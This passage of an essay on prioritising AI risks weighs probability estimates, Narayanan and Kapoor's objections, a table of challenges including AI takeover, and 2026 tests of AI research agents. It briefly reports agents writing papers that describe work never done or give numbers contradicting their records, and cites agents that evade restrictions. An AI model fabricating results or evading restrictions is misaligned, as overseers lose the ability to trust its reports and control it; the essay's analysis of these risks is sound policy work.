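The same arithmetic can also make a danger look too small. If very capable AI made each of the other four steps 90% likely, the total would be 46%. A list also contains many dangers. Suppose ten challenges each need five steps with a 70% chance, and all ten share the first two steps, such as an intelligence explosion followed by a technology explosion. If the remaining steps are independent, the chance that at least one challenge arrives is:

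$$0.7^2\left(1 - (1 - 0.7^3)^{10}\right) \approx 0.48$$

Any particular challenge on the list would probably never arise, but there would be an almost even chance of facing at least one. This favours preparations that help with many challenges over a separate plan for each.

A 17% chance is easily enough to justify cheap preparation. Suppose it costs $200 million to write and audit rules on who can command military AI, and that the rules would prevent $10 billion of damage if the danger arrived. The preparation breaks even at a probability of:

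$$\frac{\$0.2\ \text{billion}}{\$10\ \text{billion}} = 2\%$$

At 17%, the expected benefit is $1.7 billion, more than eight times the cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the 70% is made up. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such data or rules, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it was zero all along. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war, because it depends on events nobody can measure in advance.

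A break-even figure partly answers this objection, because officials need to decide only whether the chance is above 2%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number. But they may be unable to decide even that if one expert says 0.1% and another says 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument is stronger against a ban on developing AI than against rules on military command, which mostly restrict the government itself.

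### Three questions for each entry

Whoever compiles the list can test each entry without settling these disputes. They can ask whether the challenge depends on an intelligence explosion, whether there is already evidence of the challenge, and whether the recommended action would be worthwhile anyway. Actions that pass the third test resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies, which help whatever happens with AI. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a strong free press.

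| Challenge | Needs an intelligence explosion? | Evidence now | Action worthwhile anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No | Strong | Yes, repairing known flaws |
| Responsibility for AI agents | No | Strong | Yes, deciding who compensates victims |
| Persuasion and distrust | No | Strong in experiments, unclear in elections | Yes, testing chatbots' honesty |
| Job losses | No, unless nearly all jobs go | Some, among young workers | Yes, helping people find work |
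| Engineered pathogens | No | Disputed | Yes, equipment also protects against natural diseases |
| Seizure of power by people | Only if AI must replace most soldiers and officials | Indirect | Yes, limiting any one person's control of weapons |
| Competition for space resources | Only for very large industry | Some, in crowded orbits | Yes, rules for satellites |
| Digital minds | No | Disputed | Partly, cheap precautions cost little |
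| Gradual disempowerment | Not necessarily, but AI must do most work | Weak | Yes, widening ownership |
| AI takeover | Probably | Indirect, from agents that evade restrictions | Mostly, outside testing also finds ordinary faults |
| Lasting entrenchment of values | Probably | Weak | Yes, expiry dates in treaties |
| Vast drone armies and nuclear arsenals | Yes, for the largest numbers | Some, from existing weapons | Yes, norms on autonomous weapons |
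| Nanotechnology and preference-shaping | Probably | Very little | No, beyond a few experts |
| Settlement of other stars | Yes | None | No, though a ban would cost little today |

Cyberattacks, responsibility for agents, persuasion and job losses do well on all three questions, and would belong on a government's list even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Nanotechnology and the settlement of other stars do badly on all three, so the charge of speculation is fairest for them. For most of the other challenges, someone who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion could still support the action in the last column.

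The answers depend a lot on which action the compiler chooses. Testing AI systems is worthwhile in almost any future, but halting the training of new models would be a serious mistake if the danger turned out to be imaginary. An action can also be worthwhile without being the best use of the money. Protective equipment competes for funding with vaccines and hospital beds, and someone who doubts that AI will help people make pathogens would buy less of it.

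Familiar dangers also tend to score higher on these questions, although an unprecedented one could have the highest stakes on the list. A low score is therefore a reason to devote few resources to an entry for now, and to decide what new evidence would justify more.

On some questions, no choice is safe under both views of AI. Keeping the most powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate wealth and power, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the greater danger. Releasing models freely would avoid that concentration but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want many parties to have access to the best AI, so on this question they are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than to people who favor tight central control.

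### What the results of 2026 have changed

AI has recently solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, which refutes Bryson's 2023 claim that language models are, and always will be, like a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question. METR also tentatively attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 judgement that self-improving AI was nowhere close now looks much weaker.

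The Knight First Amendment Institute essay made two predictions that are easier to check. The first was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. AI has since become roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters, so the prediction still holds, but by a far smaller margin than in 2025. The second was that AI would be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The large persuasion experiments don't test this, because participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy or a conspiracy theory.

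The claim that AI can't yet do open-ended research has held up better. In the test where reviewers rejected AI-written papers, Kapoor's team gave an AI system the research questions behind two papers submitted to a leading conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' own authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), an article from Nature Portfolio. The system ran hundreds of experiments and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing unused.

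Larger tests found similar weaknesses. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine leading agents each wrote 15 papers following up research by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could find a new training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the paper's method did.

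These results may not last. The system Kapoor's team tested used Claude Opus 4.8, an older model than the one that beat human experts in TasteVal, and some researchers think better controls around the model would fix part of the problem. Agents already do better on shorter tasks. OpenAI reports that its agents complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, though it still describes people as central to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

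The case for slow adoption is the hardest to test with results like these. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone less so. This is consistent because their claim is about society, not models, and the absence of mass job losses so far fits it. But then supporters need to name the evidence that would change their minds. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying that a fairly general personal assistant that worked without any setup in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his view. People could argue for years about whether today's agents qualify, so the share of working hours in which people use AI would be a clearer measure. If that share rose from a few per cent to more than half within two or three years, it would be much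 harder to argue that adoption has to take decades.
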